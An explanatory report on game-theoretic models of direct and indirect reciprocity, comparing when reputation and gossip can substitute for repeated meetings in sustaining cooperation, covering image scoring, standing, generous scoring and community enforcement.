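# Direct and indirect reciprocity combined: when reputation can stand in for repeated meetings

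## Direct and indirect reciprocity, and what each requires

Direct and indirect reciprocity are two explanations of why people help others who are not their relatives, even when they give something up to do so. In direct reciprocity, people help those who have helped them. In indirect reciprocity, people help those who have helped others. They learn who has helped by watching or through gossip, which means reports, true or false, about an absent person's conduct. Biologists, economists and game theorists study both kinds of reciprocity, mostly with small mathematical models and laboratory games. Much of this research bears on the practical question of whether reputation can replace a long acquaintance between two people who will probably never meet again.

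The biologist Robert Trivers described direct reciprocity in 1971, calling it reciprocal altruism, and mentioned that a third party might also return the help. Another biologist, Richard Alexander, coined the term "indirect reciprocity" and based an account of moral systems on it in a 1987 book. Sigmund (2013), in *The basis of morality*, quotes Alexander's view that indirect reciprocity grows out of direct reciprocity "in the presence of interested audiences". For example, Carla sees Ana help Ben, concludes that Ana is worth dealing with, and starts a long exchange of favours with her. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in a pair of papers, *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, found that cooperation could still hold without these long exchanges, in a mathematical model of a population whose members practically never meet the same partner twice.

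### The donation game

Most of these models use the donation game, in which one person can pay a cost c to give another a larger benefit b. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and Ana and Ben decide at the same moment whether to help each other. If both help, each gains b − c = 2. If both refuse, each gets 0. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 3. As *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) sets out, these payoffs make the game a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a situation where each person does better by refusing, but both do worse if both refuse than if both help.

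Suppose Ana and Ben are strangers, nobody is watching, and they will never meet again. If Ben helps, Ana gets 2 by helping and 3 by refusing. If Ben refuses, she gets −1 by helping and 0 by refusing. Whatever Ben does, refusing leaves her better off by 1, the cost of helping. The same is true for Ben, so mutual refusal is the only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Ana may still help out of kindness, but she has a self-interested reason to help only if her choice affects what she receives later, either because she will meet Ben again or because somebody else will find out.

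### Two conditions of the same form

Start with Ben coming back. Let δ be the re-meeting probability, the chance that two people who have just met will meet again. They then have 1/(1 − δ) meetings on average. The best-known strategy for this situation is tit-for-tat: help at the first meeting, and afterwards do whatever the partner did last time. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, compares it with the unconditional defector, a player who never helps. Two tit-for-tat players help at every meeting, so each collects (b − c)/(1 − δ) in total. An unconditional defector who meets a tit-for-tat player collects b once and nothing afterwards. Among tit-for-tat players, then, helping beats never helping if

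(b − c)/(1 − δ) > b, which simplifies to δ > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1 the threshold is 1/3, or one and a half meetings on average. At δ = 0.5 the tit-for-tat player earns 4 and the defector 3. At δ = 0.2 the defector still earns 3, but the tit-for-tat player earns only 2.5. (Tit-for-tat has a weakness that this sum leaves out: one mistaken refusal sets off a chain of retaliation, which generous tit-for-tat cuts short by forgiving some refusals.)

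Now let every partner be new. Memory of past dealings is useless here, and what matters is reputation knowledge, k, the chance that you know a new partner's past conduct. (Nowak and Sigmund write q for it.) Discriminators refuse known defectors and help everyone else, so a partner with no known record gets the benefit of the doubt. In a population of discriminators, a discriminator gives help and gets help, and earns b − c per round. An unconditional defector pays nothing and gets b only from partners who have not heard, a fraction 1 − k of them. Helping beats never helping if

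b − c > (1 − k)b, which simplifies to k > c/b.

The threshold is again 1/3, here the share of partners who must know your record before helping earns more than never helping. If half of them know it, helping earns 2 and never helping earns 1.5. If only a fifth know it, helping still earns 2, but never helping earns 2.4.

The two conditions have the same form, with re-meeting in one and knowledge in the other, and the resemblance goes further than the thresholds. Divide the tit-for-tat totals by the expected number of meetings, and both games have one and the same table of average payoffs, where x stands for δ in the first game and for k in the second:

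| | Partner is a reciprocator | Partner is an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocator earns** | b − c | −(1 − x)c |
| **Unconditional defector earns** | (1 − x)b | 0 |

*Correction to 'Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes'* (Ito and Tanimoto, 2020) withdrew an earlier finding that direct and indirect reciprocity relax the dilemma in different ways, because the recalculated payoff matrices were identical. In both games, x is the probability that a person who refuses later faces consequences for it.

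Knowledge of a partner's record can replace repeated meetings with the same partner, but players still need enough rounds with others. The short derivation of k > c/b assumes that defectors already have a record and that helpers live long enough to be helped in return. In Nowak and Sigmund's fuller model, everyone starts with a clean record and is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient in each round. Discriminators then resist defectors only if k > c/b and the average number of rounds in a lifetime exceeds (bk + c)/(bk − c). For b = 3 and c = 1, that means more than two rounds when everybody's record is known, and more than five when k is one half. Sigmund (2012), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, gives a more compact condition for a related model. Ignoring failed attempts to help, it is c < kwb, where w is the chance of another round with anybody. The product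 kw must therefore exceed c/b, which is 1/3 in this example. If w = 0.5 and k = 0.6, each exceeds 1/3, but cooperation fails because their product is only 0.3.

A later model puts a figure on how far the need for the *same* partner can drop. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, let random pairs from a population of n people meet while everyone else looks on, each onlooker mistaking help for refusal, or refusal for help, with probability ε, the observation error. When players respond to everything they see, full cooperation can be an equilibrium if

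δ > c / [b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)].

For fifty people, an error rate of one in a hundred, b = 3 and c = 1, the required probability that a given pair meets again is about 0.01, compared with 1/3 under direct reciprocity. A person with forty-nine possible partners and a 0.01 chance of meeting any given one of them again still has roughly a one-in-three chance of a further meeting with somebody. The old threshold therefore still applies, but to the chance of a further meeting with anyone in the community rather than with a particular partner.

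### Image scoring, standing and the leading eight

So far "reputation" has meant only a record of refusals. Nowak and Sigmund's own rule, image scoring, judges people only by whether they helped, whoever the recipient was. Each player's score starts at zero, rises by one with each act of help and falls by one with each refusal, and donors help recipients whose score reaches some minimum. In one of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, 100 players had an average of 2.5 interactions each per generation, the benefit of help was ten times its cost, and more successful strategies left more offspring. After 166 generations, every player helped exactly those whose score was zero or higher.

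In that run, everyone knew every score. When only about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each act, cooperation was much less common in larger groups, where those onlookers were a smaller share of the group. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population over the long run in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50, and 18% in groups of 100.

Image scoring also has a flaw that better information does not fix. Suppose Ben is a known defector and Ana refuses to help him. Such refusals keep defectors in check, but onlookers record a refusal and Ana's own score falls. Refusing Ben saves Ana c now, but she loses b later if the next partner is a discriminator who has heard of it, an expected loss of kb. Whenever k > c/b, which is the condition for discriminators to hold out against defectors at all, Ana does better to help Ben. Discriminators avoid this loss while there is nobody to refuse. Once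 refusals occur, people who help everyone do better than discriminators, and defectors can easily invade a population of people who help everyone. In Nowak and Sigmund's longer simulations with mutation, discriminators gave way to indiscriminate helpers, defectors moved in, and discriminators then displaced the defectors, repeating the cycle.

The economist Robert Sugden had already proposed a rule that fixes this, called standing, in 1986. Everyone begins in good standing and keeps it by helping others in good standing; refusing to help someone in bad standing does not harm your own. If Ben is in bad standing, Ana can now refuse him without losing her good standing, so she benefits from discriminating. Nowak and Sigmund thought standing was a good approximation of how people behave, but kept the cruder rule partly because standing requires more information. An onlooker who sees Ana refuse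 Ben has to know what Ben did before, whether his own refusals were justified, and so on back through earlier encounters. An onlooker who gets Ben's standing wrong will also get Ana's wrong.

Standing is one of many conceivable rules. If people are either good or bad, and the verdict on a donor may depend on the act, on the donor's reputation and on the recipient's, there are 256 ways to assign verdicts. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa went through them in 2004 and 2006 and found eight, the "leading eight", that keep a population cooperating almost fully and leave no opening for rare players who act differently. Glynatsi, Hilbe and colleagues (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list what the eight have in common:

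- good people help good people and stay good;
- anyone who refuses a good person becomes bad;
- a good person may refuse a bad one without blame;
- a bad person recovers by helping a good one.

The eight differ in the reputation they assign to a good person who helps a bad one, and to a bad person who helps or refuses another bad one. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) singled out one of the eight, stern judging, for its simplicity. Under this rule, anyone who helps a bad person becomes bad and anyone who refuses a bad person becomes good.

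Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed public reputations, on which everyone agrees, for example because a single observer reports each act and everyone adopts that observer's verdict. When opinions are private, Carla may think Ben is good while Dan thinks he is bad. If Ana then refuses to help Ben, Carla thinks she did wrong and Dan thinks she did right, so their disagreement about Ben leads to one about Ana. Image scoring does not spread disagreement this way because it ignores who the recipient was, whereas stern judging breaks down with even slight gaps in what people observe. The textbook condition k > c/b does not account for any of this, because it treats whatever people know as true.

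### What it would mean for reputation to substitute for repeated meetings

The claim that reputation substitutes for repeated meetings can mean that reputation can sustain cooperation among people who meet too seldom for tit-for-tat. In this sense, cooperation is an equilibrium, so if everyone already helps according to reputation, nobody gains by stopping. The formula from Pal and colleagues shows that this holds in their model if observation is reliable enough. It does not rule out other equilibria. In the payoff table above, a population of unconditional defectors is also stable, because a lone reciprocator among them only loses by helping.

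A stronger claim is that evolution or learning would lead a population to cooperation. With b = 3 and c = 1, the same table implies that reciprocators outperform defectors only once they make up more than half of the population at x = 0.5, or more than an eighth at x = 0.8. Reciprocators must first become that common, and a population may not reach a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. Pal and colleagues also studied generalized reciprocity, in which people who have received help pass it on to someone else. It has a cooperative equilibrium under the same condition as direct reciprocity, δ > c/b. Yet when they simulated populations restricted to it, with players imitating successful others and a re-meeting probability of 0.99, defection still took over. Indirect reciprocity did better in the same kind of simulation, and at δ = 0.5 it was the only one of the three forms under which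 populations settled on cooperation.

Finally, the claim can be that people *do* use reputation in this way, helping strangers with good records where they would otherwise have relied on personal experience. Establishing this requires experiments and historical cases rather than a model, and they must distinguish people who consult a reputation because they lack experience of a partner from people who would consult it anyway.

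There are three competing views on these claims. The first is that reputation replaces experience where partners seldom meet, because the whole community can respond to a refusal to cooperate even if the victim never gets the chance. The second is that experience works better wherever partners meet again, because people know how a partner treated them but can't be sure that gossip is accurate. The third is that the two work best together, with people relying on reputation at the first meeting and correcting it from experience afterwards.

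## The case that reputation can replace repeated meetings

If a whole community can respond to a refusal, then knowledge of people's records should make up for a shortage of repeated meetings. A small calculation gives a first idea of the rate of exchange. It is an illustration that joins the two sums above, not a result from the literature. Suppose Ben never helps. With probability k, a new partner already knows his record and refuses him from the start. A partner who does not know it helps him once, remembers what happened, and refuses him at every later meeting. Ben therefore gets (1 − k)b from a partner in total, on average, while two reciprocators earn (b − c)/(1 − δ) each. Helping beats never helping if

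(b − c)/(1 − δ) > (1 − k)b, which simplifies to 1 − (1 − δ)(1 − k) > c/b.

The left-hand side of the simplified condition is the chance that Ben's partner either knows his record beforehand or gets another meeting in which to refuse him. Without any information the condition becomes δ > c/b, and without any repeated meetings it becomes k > c/b. Between these extremes, a higher k makes up for a lower δ, and vice versa. If c/b = 1/3, k must exceed about 0.26 when δ, the chance of meeting again, is 0.1, about 0.17 when δ is 0.2, and about 0.05 when δ is 0.3.

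This calculation favors reputation in two ways. It assumes that whatever people know about Ben is true, and it compares reputation only with unconditional defection. It leaves out people who help everybody, including Ben, although such players are the ones who undermine image scoring. A harder test would let people misjudge each other and let a deviator use any strategy.

### A model that contains both kinds of reciprocity

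Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, built a model that passes this harder test under some conditions. *The Evolution of a Unified Framework of Reciprocity*, a short account by one of the team, traces the idea to earlier work on "crosstalk", where a player's experience with one partner sometimes affects how the player treats another. The team took strategies no more complicated than tit-for-tat and added one number for how much attention a player gives to other people's interactions.

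Two randomly chosen members of a population of n play one round of the donation game. Everyone else watches with an observation error of ε, while in the basic version the two players make no mistakes about each other. After the round, the process either stops or continues with another random pair, so whether the same two people meet again depends on chance. Fifty people form 1,225 possible pairs, so the expected number of further games across the population must be 1,225 for any given pair to expect one more.

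Each player privately labels every other player good or bad, helps the good ones and refuses the bad ones. A strategy consists of four probabilities, (y, p, q, λ):

- y is the chance of treating someone as good when the player knows nothing about them;
- p is the chance of labelling someone good who has just helped;
- q is forgiveness, the chance of labelling someone good who has just refused;
- λ is receptivity, the chance of updating the label after watching that person deal with a third party.

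Each new label replaces the old one, so only the latest action that a player takes into account matters. Tit-for-tat is (1, 1, 0, 0) in this notation. The strategy (1, 1, 0, 1) is a simple form of image scoring, in which players judge a person only by their last action towards anyone. An unconditional defector has y = p = q = 0. At λ = 0, players use only their own experience. At λ = 1, they still use it but give it no special weight, so if Ben refused Ana yesterday and helped Carla today, Ana now thinks he is good.

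Because the labels are private, one misreading can leave Carla and Dan with different opinions of Ben. The disagreement does not spread as it does under stern judging, and it can end as soon as both see his next action correctly.

### Why the right amount of forgiveness leaves nothing to gain

Take direct reciprocity first. Suppose Ben always helps Ana after she has helped him, and forgives a refusal with probability q. If Ana helps him now, she pays c. She also raises the chance that he helps at their next meeting from q to 1, and that meeting takes place with probability δ. Her choice has no effect on anything after that, because Ben responds only to her latest action. Helping and refusing are therefore equally good for her if

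c = δ(1 − q)b, or q = 1 − c/(δb).

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.5, the required forgiveness is 1/3. Helping Ben lowers Ana's payoff by 1. It also raises his chance of helping her next time by 2/3, which is worth 2 to her if there is a next time. The chance of that is 1/2, so she expects to get exactly 1 back.

The same balance holds at every meeting, so Ana's total is the same whether she always helps, never helps, alternates, or follows a plan based on everything that has happened so far. A strategy that fixes the other player's payoff in this way is called an equalizer. If everyone in a population uses the same equalizer, no one can gain by switching, so the population is in a Nash equilibrium. Generous tit-for-tat with exactly this level of forgiveness is the equalizer that also keeps people helping each other. Maarten Boerlijst, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund described equalizers for repeated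 games in 1997, and William Press and Freeman Dyson made them widely known in 2012 as part of a larger family of strategies that control how the two players' payoffs relate.

For reputation the argument needs one more step. Let w be the chance that Ana plays another game with *anybody*. Her next partner will almost certainly be one of the onlookers and not Ben. If she helped Ben, that onlooker saw help with probability 1 − ε, and if she refused him, the onlooker "saw" help with probability ε. Her help therefore raises the next partner's chance of helping by (1 − 2ε)(1 − q), and in a large population she is indifferent if

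c = w(1 − 2ε)(1 − q)b.

Schmid and colleagues call the resulting strategy generous scoring. Their exact formula also covers the small chance that Ana's next partner is Ben himself:

q = 1 − [1 + (n − 2)δ] / [1 + (n − 2)(1 − 2ε)] × c/(δb).

In their example of fifty people with b = 1.8 and c = 1, people should forgive about 28% of the refusals they see if δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.1.

Forgiveness fixes the flaw in image scoring without the extra information that standing requires. It lowers what Ana later loses by refusing a known defector until the loss equals the c she saves. This was surprising because Ohtsuki and Iwasa had found no stable cooperative rule among rules based only on people's actions. They had searched only rules under which the same behaviour always leads to the same reputation, while under generous scoring reputation depends partly on chance.

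The proof also places no limit on a rival strategy's memory or sophistication, whereas earlier stability results for indirect reciprocity compared a norm only with others on a chosen list. The doctoral thesis *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, 2021) shows that a lone deviator's payoff depends only on how often the deviator helps, and changes linearly with it. If the others forgive too little, the payoff rises with helping, so helping everyone is best; if they forgive too much, it falls, so never helping is best. At the exact level of forgiveness in between, the payoff is the same however often the deviator helps.

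The flat line also depends on an exact level of forgiveness. In the example with 28% forgiveness, a population that forgave only 20% of refusals would reward people who help defectors, and one that forgave 35% would reward the defectors. Direct reciprocity allows more leeway if people make no mistakes about their own partners. Nobody then refuses, so people can forgive less than the formula requires, or nothing at all. Under generous scoring, the level of forgiveness always matters, because onlookers who make mistakes will sometimes refuse people who have done nothing wrong. Schmid and colleagues reply that people do not have to calculate the right level, since the players in their simulations reach similar strategies by trial and imitation. That makes the exact value less demanding than it looks, but the evidence comes from simulated players who copy success, and the equilibrium proof does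 not include such a process.

### How often people must meet

A probability cannot be negative, so these strategies exist only if the formulas give a q of at least zero. This sets a minimum re-meeting probability for each kind of reciprocity, δ₀ for direct and δ₁ for indirect:

δ₀ = c/b and δ₁ = c / [b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)].

The expression for δ₁ is the same one given earlier from Pal and colleagues, whose model reduces to this one when nobody uses generalized reciprocity. In the example with n = 50, b = 1.8 and c = 1, generous tit-for-tat needs a re-meeting probability of at least 0.56, while generous scoring with an observation error of 0.1 needs only 0.044.

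The two thresholds divide the possible situations into four regions:

| Which strategy can sustain cooperation | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | δ is below both thresholds | δ = 0.02, ε = 0.1 |
| Only generous scoring | δ lies between δ₁ and a higher δ₀ | δ = 0.3, ε = 0.1 |
| Only generous tit-for-tat | δ is above δ₀, but generous scoring needs a higher δ or cannot work at all | δ = 0.7, ε = 0.25 |
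| Either | δ is above both thresholds | δ = 0.7, ε = 0.1 |

The case for reputation rests mainly on the region where only generous scoring works. There, people meet the same partner too seldom for tit-for-tat, but others can observe their conduct fairly well. Schmid also proves that, as errors become rare, no strategy of any complexity can sustain full cooperation below the thresholds for both tit-for-tat and generous scoring. Strategies with a receptivity between 0 and 1 do not extend the range.

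A re-meeting probability of 0.044 is easier to picture as a number of games. Two people who meet again with probability δ after each meeting can expect δ/(1 − δ) further games together. Multiplying by 49 partners gives the total number of further games a person can expect. This conversion and the help rates in the last column are this report's calculations, not Schmid and colleagues'. The help rates come from putting the exact level of forgiveness into their formula for how often players regard one another as good.

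| Observation error ε | Minimum δ under generous scoring | Further games needed with anyone | Decisions in which people help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 1.25 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.032 | 1.6 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 0.044 | 2.2 | 85% |
| 0.15 | 0.070 | 3.7 | 74% |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 10.6 | 60% |
| 0.222 | 0.56 | 61 | 52% |

Generous tit-for-tat needs 1.25 further games with the same partner, while generous scoring without observation errors needs 1.25 further games with anyone, so a game with a stranger counts as much as a game with an old partner. At an error rate of one in ten, generous scoring needs about 2.2 games with anyone. That is still far fewer than generous tit-for-tat needs when players meet at random, because 1.25 further games with each of 49 partners add up to about 61.

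Reputation abruptly loses its advantage at ε = 0.222 and fails altogether near 0.227. An act of help makes an onlooker only 1 − 2ε more likely to believe that help took place, so it can never earn more than (1 − 2ε)b, however many games remain. At ε = 0.222 this equals the cost of 1. Generous scoring survives a little beyond that point only because Ana's next partner is sometimes the person she has just dealt with, who made no mistake about what she did. With a larger benefit, reputation can tolerate more errors. At b = 3, it keeps its advantage until observers get one action in three wrong.

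Schmid and colleagues call a strategy fully cooperative if everyone helps *as errors become rare*, so the help rates in the table can be well below 100% when errors are common. At ε = 0.1, people under generous scoring still refuse 15% of the time, because they have misread someone and do not forgive. At ε = 0.2 they refuse 40% of the time, although the strategy is still an equilibrium. Playing more games does not reduce this share, because a longer future also requires people to forgive more, and the two effects cancel. Error rates therefore need to be well below the limit of 0.222 for reputation to match the cooperation of a long acquaintance, and not just sustain some cooperation.

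Schmid derives from the formula that cooperation becomes easier to sustain as n grows, if everything else stays the same. This can give a misleading impression of large populations, because it holds fixed the chance that any *given pair* meets again, so a person with more possible partners plays more games. A re-meeting probability of 0.044 gives each person about 4.5 further games in a population of a hundred, compared with 2.2 in a population of fifty. If one counts games per person instead, population size makes almost no difference. At ε = 0.1, even a very large population needs only about 2.3 further games per person. In this model, reputation therefore works almost as well among many people as among few, on the strong assumption that everybody goes on seeing everything.

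### Onlookers who miss games and partners who make mistakes

Schmid drops that assumption in an extension where onlookers see only a fraction ν of other people's games. The threshold for generous scoring becomes

δ₁ = c / [b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)ν].

This refines the trade-off between knowledge and repeated meetings in the opening illustration. In the example with ε = 0.1, the minimum re-meeting probability rises from 0.044 to 0.08 if people see half of the games, and to about 0.26 if they see a tenth. The corresponding number of games with anyone rises from 2.2 to about 4.3 and then to about 17.

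Missing information does less harm than wrong information. As long as (1 − 2ε)b exceeds c, the threshold for generous scoring stays below c/b for any ν above zero, so reputation keeps some advantage over direct reciprocity even if people see very little. An onlooker who missed Ana's latest game still has a label for her from an earlier one, and the few who did see it will remember it for longer. Missing information therefore only delays the reward for helping. More games can make up for that delay, but they can't make up for an error rate that is too high.

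How well reputation compares with experience also depends on an assumption about experience. In the basic model, people never misjudge what their own partner did, which is convenient but not always realistic. A buyer whose parcel never arrives may not know whether the seller failed to send it or the post lost it. If people misjudge their own partners as often as they misjudge others, Schmid and colleagues find that the thresholds become

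δ₀ = c / [(1 − 2ε)b] and δ₁ = c / [(n − 1)(1 − 2ε)b − (n − 2)c].

At ε = 0.1, the minimum for direct reciprocity rises from 0.56 to 0.69, while the minimum for indirect reciprocity stays at about 0.044. Each now requires about 2.3 further games, with the same partner for direct reciprocity and with anyone for indirect, so one game with anyone again substitutes for one game with the same partner. The region where only direct reciprocity works disappears, because both kinds reach their limit at the same error rate, and anyone who can expect enough games with one partner can expect at least as many across all partners. In terms of equilibria, then, experience can outdo reputation only to the extent that people judge their own partners more accurately than they judge others.

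People can also fail to do what they intended, for instance by forgetting to help. These slips affect both kinds of reciprocity because both the partner and onlookers see them. Schmid shows that a slip rate of e has the same effect on the thresholds as cutting the benefit from b to (1 − 2e)b. With b = 1.8 and slips in one action out of ten, the benefit is effectively 1.44. Direct reciprocity then needs a re-meeting probability of 0.69, while reputation needs about 0.11 at an observation error of 0.1. Slips also lower the observation error at which reputation loses its advantage, from 0.22 to about 0.15.

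In this model, reputation can sustain cooperation without any help from personal experience. Players who use generous scoring at λ = 1 still take notice of what their partners do to them, so Schmid also tested a version in which people who rely on reputation ignore their own dealings completely. In the running example with ε = 0.1, this moves the threshold only from 0.044 to 0.045. The difference is small because, with fifty people and random pairs, Ana's last game before she meets Ben again is nearly always with somebody else.

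### Beyond the donation game

All these results use the donation game, where refusing saves the same amount, c, whatever the other person does. In many real situations, the amount saved depends on what the other person does. Two people may achieve much more together than the sum of what each contributes, or one person's effort may make the other's unnecessary. *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* (Hübner, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to every two-person game that meets three conditions: the players do better if both cooperate than if both refuse, each prefers the other to cooperate, and when only one cooperates, the one who refuses does better.

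Their first finding counts against generous scoring. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse, while a lone refuser gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Ana then gains 2 by refusing a cooperator but only 1 by refusing a refuser, so a single level of forgiveness cannot cancel both temptations. Hübner and colleagues prove that with more than two players and some observation error, no strategy of the (y, p, q, λ) kind that responds to third-party information can be an equilibrium unless the game has the special additive payoffs of the donation game. Any small change to those payoffs breaks the equilibrium. The successful deviator in their proof cooperates as often as everyone else but uses events in other pairs to choose when to cooperate. Such timing is worthless in the donation game because the cost of helping does not depend on what the partner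 does.

The remedy is to remember slightly more. A memory-1 strategy takes into account what *both* people did in the latest relevant game, and so has four probabilities of cooperating where the simpler strategies have two. For the prisoner's dilemma above, with fifty players, a receptivity of one half, an error rate of one in a thousand and δ = 0.99, Hübner and colleagues calculated these:

| What the person did in the latest relevant game | Chance that others now cooperate with that person |
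|---|---|
| Cooperated with a cooperator | 1.000 |
| Cooperated with a refuser | 1.000 |
| Refused a refuser | 0.666 |
| Refused a cooperator | 0.331 |

Refusing a cooperator lowers the chance of future cooperation by about two thirds, and refusing a refuser lowers it by about one third, which matches temptations of 2 and 1. Like standing, the rule treats refusing a refuser more leniently. However, onlookers need to know only what happened in the same game, whereas standing requires them to know about earlier encounters.

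With strategies of this kind, Hübner and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in every game of the class, through direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity or any mixture, provided that people meet often enough and errors are rare enough. The proof does not require people to agree about each other's reputations or to play for ever. If refusing a cooperator is tempting and nobody makes mistakes, the minimum re-meeting probability is

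1 / (1 + [1 + (n − 2)λ]G),

where G is a ratio that depends only on the payoffs. In the donation game G = (b − c)/c, which brings back the thresholds of Schmid and colleagues without errors. In the prisoner's dilemma above G = 1, so the minimum is 0.5 for direct reciprocity and 0.02 for indirect reciprocity among fifty people. The same conversion into games as before gives 1/G further games with one partner, or 1/G further games with anyone. Without errors, the one-for-one exchange between old partners and strangers is therefore a general feature of these games and not a peculiarity of the donation game.

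The class also includes games in which cooperation is easier. In a stag hunt, where two hunters catch large prey only if both take part, nobody gains by refusing to cooperate with a cooperator, so always cooperating is an equilibrium even without experience or reputation. Observation errors again favour direct experience, and in some games only direct reciprocity still has an equalizer. To check the proofs, Hübner and colleagues simulated three games in which 49 players used an equalizer and the fiftieth tried a hundred random strategies. In each game, all hundred strategies earned the same average payoff.

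That result also points to a weakness, because people who deviate from an equalizer do just as well as everyone else. In a population of generous scorers, people who help everyone can become more common by chance, and once there are enough of them, it becomes advantageous never to help. Glynatsi and colleagues also found equalizers among the norms for public reputations, but did not count them as evolutionarily stable, because their definition requires a rare deviator to do strictly worse than everyone else.

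Never helping is also an equilibrium in the donation game, however likely players are to meet again and however accurate the onlookers are. The proofs therefore show that reputation can sustain cooperation among people who already cooperate, even when the probability of meeting again is far too low for tit-for-tat to work. They do not show how a population would start to cooperate, or which kind of reciprocity it would adopt where both are possible. When Schmid and colleagues simulated that choice, players who met often came to rely on their own experience.

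## Communities and trade networks whose members seldom meet

Generous scoring works only if other people learn how someone has behaved. Economists who study trade approached the same problem by starting with a community in which no news travels, since a merchant often knows only how his own customers and suppliers have treated him.

### Cooperation among strangers without any news

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) and *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) model people who pair up at random in every period to play a prisoner's dilemma. The players do not recognise their partners or learn what happens in other pairs. If Ben defects against Ana, she cannot single him out for retaliation later, because she would not recognise him.

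Under Kandori's "contagion" strategy, people help until someone refuses to help them, and from then on they refuse everyone. If Ana refuses Ben today, Ben refuses Carla tomorrow, Ben and Carla each refuse somebody the day after, and in time someone refuses Ana. She helps Ben because refusing him would eventually ruin cooperation for her too.

The number of people who refuse roughly doubles each period until they are a large part of the community. In a group of fifty, one refusal spreads to about half the members in five periods and nearly all in eight. A group of a thousand needs only about five periods more. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of this literature, Wolitzky (2022) gives the more general result that the threat deters people if they are patient relative to the *logarithm* of the group's size.

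Let β be the chance that the game goes on for another period. Economists call β the discount factor, because people who care less about later payoffs make the same calculation. Suppose the donation game has b = 3 and c = 1, and refusals spread at exactly their average rate. Among fifty people, contagion deters an unconditional defector if β is above roughly 0.8, which means about four further meetings with anyone. Tit-for-tat requires half a further meeting with the *same* partner, which takes about 24 further meetings in all if fifty people meet at random. Among a thousand people, contagion requires about eight further meetings and tit-for-tat about five hundred. In theory, people who cannot recognise each other can therefore sustain cooperation with far fewer meetings than acquaintances who each respond only to how their own partners have treated them.

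### Why the threat is fragile

This calculation shows that Ana should not start a collapse, but not that Ben should pass it on. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* that someone who meets a refusal in the first period can infer that very few people are refusing so far. If Ben goes on helping, he slows the spread and enjoys cooperation for longer. Kandori addressed this by assuming that helping a person who refuses is very costly, so that Ben would rather refuse. That cost must rise with the size of the group, and eventually it becomes implausible. The assumption also fails in the donation game, where helping costs c whatever the partner does.

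Ellison solved the problem by making the punishment milder. Everyone sees a random public signal after each period, and some signals trigger an amnesty, after which everyone helps again. If amnesties are too frequent, Ana has too little to fear from refusing, and if they are too rare, Ben wants to hold back the collapse. Ellison showed that when people are patient enough, there is always a frequency in between that makes Ana just indifferent about starting a collapse. Ben is then willing to spread one, because each additional refuser does less damage once others are already refusing. In the example with fifty people and β = 0.95, the right chance of an amnesty is about 15% per period. Ellison also showed how to do without the public signal, by dividing the periods among several separate games played in rotation, so that a refusal in one game doesn't affect the others.

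Amnesties also limit the damage from mistakes. A single accidental refusal eventually ends all cooperation under Kandori's strategy, but under Ellison's, cooperation starts again after a while, so rare mistakes do little harm. This holds for a group of fixed size, but if the group keeps growing while each person's error rate stays the same, eventually somebody is almost always making a mistake.

People who never help do more harm than people who slip, because an amnesty does not change their behaviour. In *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) assume that each member of an anonymous community may, with some small independent probability, be an unconditional defector. They prove that cooperation then disappears as the group grows, whatever strategies the others use and however patient they are. This is because if Ana always refuses to help, the community looks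 exactly as it would with one more defector. Since nobody knows how many defectors there are, and one more hardly changes how others behave in a large group, Ana can refuse at little risk.

By their formula, if each member of a community of 10,000 has a 1% chance of being a defector, the others can earn on average at most about 12% of what full cooperation would give them, assuming b = 3 and c = 1. In a community of a million, the limit is about 1.2%. Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest this as a reason for people to deal in small groups, which are more likely to contain no defectors.

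Even without such defectors, contagion works poorly in ordinary buying and selling. A buyer who receives shoddy goods from one seller still expects the next to be honest, so refusing to buy from the next would mean missing a good purchase without punishing the one who cheated. Joyee Deb and Julio González-Díaz found strategies that overcome this problem in large communities with patient members, but the strategies are intricate. Cheating at the start goes unpunished for a long time, so that when punishment begins, a cheated buyer can assume that many others have been cheated too.

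Recognition lets Ana refuse only the people who have refused her, which helps if each pair meets often. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that if pairs meet rarely, cooperation still fails in large groups with a few unconditional defectors, because Ana learns one fact about one person at each meeting and would need to learn about thousands. Partners can solve this problem by telling each other, before they play, whom they have blacklisted. The names of defectors then spread about as fast as contagion does, but people refuse only those on the list. In its simplest form this is only an approximate equilibrium, and an exact one requires more complicated strategies. Still, the result is the strongest theoretical reason in this literature to think that large communities need gossip as well as experience.

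### Labels that record standing, and simple records

Kandori's second result concerns communities in which everyone carries a visible label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence. If the labels change according to a fixed rule, the community can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone. In Kandori's construction, a cheat's label changes from innocent to guilty. Others may then treat the cheat badly for a set number of periods without losing their own innocence, and the cheat becomes innocent again after accepting this treatment.

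This is a form of standing in which punishment lasts a fixed time. It removes the main defects of contagion, because innocent people no longer suffer and each offence does limited damage. But, as with standing, somebody has to track both partners' labels.

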